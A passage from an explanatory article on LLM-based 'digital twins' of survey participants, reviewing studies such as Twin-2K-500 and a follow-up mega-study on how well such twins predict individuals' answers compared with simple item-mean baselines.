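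Richer information didn't improve predictions of individual players either. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.27 for the demographic simulation and 0.29 for the best one, compared with 0.28 for always predicting the average choice. The 66% that Stanford HAI reported for the games looks much better because it comes from correlating each person's five choices with the simulation's five. A simulation can do well on this just by predicting larger amounts in the games where people tend to hand over more.

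Predicting which people are more generous within one game is a harder test. The average correlation was 0.11 for the best simulation and 0.04 for the demographic one. People aren't very consistent in these games, with a retest correlation of 0.44, but by the square-root rule a perfect predictor would still reach about 0.66. Inconsistency therefore explains only a small part of the failure.

The interviews probably don't contain the relevant information. Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring a person's choice in only 5.5% of cases, and in 1% for the prisoner's dilemma. People who describe their values to an interviewer may also behave differently when money is at stake. Park and colleagues suggest collecting hypothetical choices about dividing money, or records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use. Either would give the model evidence of behaviour, and two hours of talking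 about family, health and politics apparently provide very little of that.

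## Digital twins: the average answer and the individual

A digital twin is a model that has extensive data about one real person and answers as that person. Park and colleagues built theirs mainly from interviews, which other researchers can't freely download. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public alternative, *Twin-2K-500*, from questionnaires. They recruited Americans through Prolific in early 2025, and 2,058 people completed all four waves, which took almost two and a half hours in total. The first three waves contained 500 questions: 14 on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences such as attitudes to risk, 48 from classic experiments on judgement, and 40 on whether the participant would buy a product at a given price. The fourth wave repeated the 88 questions in the last two groups to measure how consistently people answered.

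Each twin was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which predicted one person's answers to the 88 questions from a prompt containing that person's answers to the other questions. A yes-or-no prediction scored 1 if it matched the person's answer and 0 if it didn't. A prediction on a scale scored 1 minus the error divided by the scale's range, so predicting 6 for somebody who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 71.7% and the participants' own second answers averaged 81.7%. Dividing the first by the second gives the twins a retest-normalised accuracy of 88%. Random guessing averaged 59.2%, or 72% when normalised in the same way. The twins' average was a little over halfway from guessing to the retest.

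As a group, the twins reproduced about half of the classic experimental effects. Seeing a high number first raises people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but 98.8% of the twins gave the right answer, 54. About 45% of the participants, but only 4% of the twins, refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk.

### The mega-study

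Four members of the same team then joined a larger group to test the twins on new material (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*). They invited the participants back for 19 studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, misinformation and luxury goods. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, and 1,784 people took part in at least one study. Each person's twin, now running on GPT-4.1 with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt, answered the same questions.

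| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model without personal information achieved 88% of the full twins' improvement over random answers. Hundreds of personal answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic details, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlations improved more clearly, but 0.197 is still weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. The model without personal information had a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.

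Accuracy and correlation can diverge because accuracy depends on how far predictions are from people's answers, while correlation depends on whether the two vary together. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and choose 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is wrong by one point, so the accuracy is the same, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. The pattern was similar for one real outcome of this kind, where correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic twins to 0.555 with full twins, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

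Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, and got their best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to zero.

### Correlation across people or across questions

Park and colleagues' 2024 study reported much higher correlations than the mega-study. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated them across each person's answers, as in the economic games described above, rather than across people. The invented ratings in this table, on a scale from 0 to 10, show how much this difference matters.

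| Statement | Ana | Ana's twin | Ben | Ben's twin | Cleo | Cleo's twin | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty matters to me | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| I enjoy big parties | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| I trust advertisements | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Correlation across questions | 0.96 | | 0.98 | | 0.89 | | |

Each twin's ratings rise and fall with those of the person it models because nearly everybody values honesty more than they trust advertisements. But on any one statement, you can't tell from the twins' ratings who agrees more. Predicting the average ratings (9, 6 and 3) for everyone would give correlations across questions of 0.92, 1.00 and 0.92, about as high as the twins'.

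The same thing happens in real data. For each of 1,567 people in the mega-study, Ahn and colleagues calculated the correlation between predicted and actual answers across questions. The average correlation was 0.350 for the twins and 0.415 for a prediction that gave everyone the other participants' average answer.

Newer models show the same gap between the two kinds of correlation. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran six models, including some from 2026, on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, which is no real improvement on the original twins. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. Correlations across questions were medium to large. Zhang and Ma conclude that twins are fairly trustworthy for recovering a person's profile of answers.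 Beating a random baseline doesn't establish this, since average answers would also beat it. Their personality experiments are better evidence, because correlations across questions were higher when the prompt contained more relevant information about the person.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn and colleagues worked out how much of each answer a twin could have predicted. Suppose the average answer to a question is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ana answers 70. Four weeks later she answers 60. Her answers might break down like this:

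70 = 40 + 5 + 20 + 5

60 = 40 + 5 + 20 − 5

The 40 is the item mean, the average human answer to that question. The other numbers add up to Ana's deviation from it. The 5 is her general tendency to give slightly higher answers than other people to most questions. The 20 is specific to her and this question, and it appears both times she answers. The last number is noise, which changes between occasions.

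A single answer can't be split in this way, but repeated answers from many people show how large the parts typically are. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of the repeated Twin-2K-500 questions, all with ordered answers. After they subtracted each question's mean, the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.612. By the same reasoning as for the noise ceiling, 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable and the other 38.8% is noise. A person's average deviation over many questions gives their general tendency, and the rest of the stable part is specific to particular questions.

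| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Standard deviation | Recovered by the twins | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 6.6 points | 32% | 88% |
| Specific to the question | 54.8% | 19.3 points | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | 16.2 points | | |

Overall, the twins explained 5.28% of the variance in deviations. Only 61.2% of that variance is stable, which is the most any predictor could explain, so the twins explained less than 9% of what was possible. Expressed as correlations, which are the square roots of these figures, the twins reached 0.23 out of a possible 0.78. The shortfall looks smaller on this scale but is still very large.

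In the mega-study, the twins explained only 4.44% of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer, but that small share does reflect the specific individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the twins' answers to other participants 10,000 times, the answers never explained more than 0.036%.

Some of the shortfall comes from the model. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, used the same personal records and learned from other participants' answers to each question. It explained 15.35% of the variance in Twin-2K-500 and 9.00% in the mega-study, two to three times as much as the twins. But 15.35% is still only a quarter of the stable variance. A personality test can't show whether somebody likes liquorice, for example, so the records probably lack most of the information the twins would need.

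### Why the average answer beats the twin

Ahn and colleagues also compared models with a baseline that predicts that each person will give the other participants' average answer. They used Twin-2K-500, the mega-study, GPT-3's answers to four ANES questions, and SocSci210, a set of 210 social science experiments. The SocSci210 model had trained on 170 of them, and the comparison used the other 40. The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100, but their definition varies slightly from row to row.

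| Data | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| Mega-study | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | 71.36 | 73.30 |

The item mean outperformed the twins in all four comparisons. On Twin-2K-500, its retest-normalised accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 89.0% for the twins in Ahn and colleagues' recalculation. This explains how Toubia and colleagues could find the twins fairly accurate while Peng and colleagues found that they barely distinguished one person from another. Predicting the average answer raises accuracy but not the correlation across people.

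It may seem odd that a twin with some information about the person does worse than a prediction with none. The reason is that the twins' answers vary too much for how little they know. Let the human answers to a question have a variance of 1. Suppose the twins' answers have the right average, a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with the human answers. Their average squared error is

1 + s² − 2ρs

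The item mean doesn't vary, so its s is 0 and its error is 1. The twins do better only if s, their spread as a share of the human spread, is less than 2ρ. In the mega-study, the best correlation was about 0.23 and the typical s was 0.63, which gives an error of 1.11. At that correlation, the twins would beat the item mean only if their spread were below 46% of the human spread. Their error would be smallest at 23%, where s equals ρ. The accuracy scores in the table use absolute errors, so this calculation shows only the mechanism. The twins also had the wrong average on many questions, which made their errors larger.

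The item mean is the average of other people's answers to a question, so it can't replace a digital twin on a question nobody has answered, but it is a useful check on a twin's accuracy scores. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using models in place of people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six included the item mean as a baseline.

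Digital twins sometimes beat such a baseline. Park and colleagues' best simulation did clearly better than always giving the most common answer, but it used a much newer model and was given the person's other answers from the same survey.

### Spread against individual match

A simulated population should vary as much as the real one, so its s should be 1. The formula then gives an error of 2 − 2ρ, which is below 1 only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. Until twins reach that correlation, a researcher has to choose between a realistic spread and the smallest error in predicting individuals.

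Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the participants' own Twin-2K-500 answers widened its spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread, as mentioned above. But the variance the model recovered from the question-specific part fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71, even though the training could also have taught it more about those participants.

If the extra spread had been pure noise, the recovered variance would have fallen by the same factor that the variance of the twins' answers rose, from 4.31 to 4.31 × (0.63/0.93)² = 1.98. This is close to the actual result, so the wider spread seems to have contained almost no information about the individuals. On Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning a smaller model raised the spread from 58% to 72% and cut the recovered variance from 5.67 points to 0.52, well below the roughly 3.7 that added noise alone would have left.

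Fine-tuning can improve individual predictions on familiar questions. In the SocSci210 experiments it had trained on, one fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations, but it explained only 0.73% in new experiments. GPT-4o-mini, without extra training on these experiments, explained 1.77% in the new ones. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model also faced familiar questions, which may be why it improved on both spread and accuracy.

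Correcting the spread afterwards has a similar drawback. Zhang and Ma adjusted their twins' personality ratings so that each rating was about as common as in a sample of real people. This consistently lowered the correlations across people.

Even without such corrections, individual and population results can move in opposite directions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, added personal details in steps to the prompts of three models on four tasks. They measured how many individual answers each model got right and the total variation distance between the simulated and real populations. Both usually improved as the prompts grew, but in 26% of the steps one improved while the other got worse. For example, when a Qwen model's prompt went from an eighth to a quarter of the available details, its answers to a question about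 immigration changed as follows.

| Answer | People | An eighth of the details | A quarter of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

The number of correct individual answers rose by about 9%, but the distance from the real population grew from 0.197 to 0.218. The model had moved answers from "quite bad", which few people chose, to "quite good", which many did. As with the 60/40 split, favouring a popular answer makes more individual predictions right, even when the model already gives that answer too often. Some of the other reversals involved changes of only one or two percent and could be due to chance.

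### What twins are good for

The best argument for twins is that many researchers don't need to predict individuals. A company that wants to know the average rating of an advertisement could accept twins that get individuals wrong, provided the average is right. In the mega-study, the twins' average answer was typically 0.35 human standard deviations from the real one. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. Their estimate is slightly generous, because they squared the average error, and the result is never larger than the average of the squared errors. The corrected figure is at most eight people, which may be enough for a rough first test of an idea, especially since twins cost very little.

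Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the match with the real population stopped improving after about 50 to 100 simulated people, because the remaining error was systematic. The mega-study's twins were, for instance, more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they were modeled on, and asking more twins would only measure that bias more precisely.

Experiments might suit twins better, because a bias that affects both conditions equally cancels out. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared effects in 12 experimental contrasts from Twin-2K-500. The twins got the direction right in seven, but only two effects were within 25% of the human size. One of the two came from the framing experiment, which tests whether people take more risks when a choice mentions losses instead of gains. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people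 and 0.94 among twins. Yet within each condition, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they were modeled on was only 0.003.

Without the human results, a researcher couldn't have known that the twins would show the framing effect but reverse the sunk cost effect. Famous experiments may also be too easy a test. Peng and colleagues found that twins stuck with a default option in a well-known experiment, as people do, but not in a new one testing the same tendency.

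A small human sample can correct the twins' average. The researcher measures the twins' average error on people who have answered the question, then subtracts it from the average of a much larger group of twins. Even with unlimited twins, this reduces the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between twins and people within each condition. If ρ is 0.20, a study of 1,000 people becomes at best as precise as one of about 1,040. Leaving out a tenth of the participants without losing precision requires a ρ above 0.32, and leaving out half requires 0.71. Across the 12 contrasts, the median ρ was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. Replacing participants in this way therefore requires twins that predict individuals' answers well, even if the goal is only to estimate an average.

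Twins look more useful for ranking people on a question nobody has asked before. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal records and on some participants' answers to each new question. The twins needed no such answers, while the model needed them from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation but only about 75 to match their accuracy.

Twins also do better on some subjects than others. Ahn and colleagues found that the Twin-2K-500 twins recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific variance in participants' support for ten policies, but less than 1% on 29 questions unrelated to policy. Similarly, GPT-3's answers to the ANES questions explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism. The results were probably better on political subjects because the prompts contained closely related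 information, such as the person's party or political views.

However, political subjects aren't easier in general. The mega-study found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others. Some of its questions, such as what people think of donors who give to both parties, have no obvious link to a person's own party.

It therefore seems more important to give a twin relevant information than to give it a lot. In three of the surveys Wang, Wang and colleagues used, the most informative fifth of the personal details contained about half of the predictive information. When Zhang and Ma predicted people's personality ratings, a subset of closely related answers worked nearly as well as the full record. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method for selecting which survey answers to use for a prediction. The method was tested on unseen people and products,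 but only with the Twin-2K-500 pricing questions. A car maker that wants twins of its customers would probably do better to ask them twenty questions about cars than three hundred about their personality.
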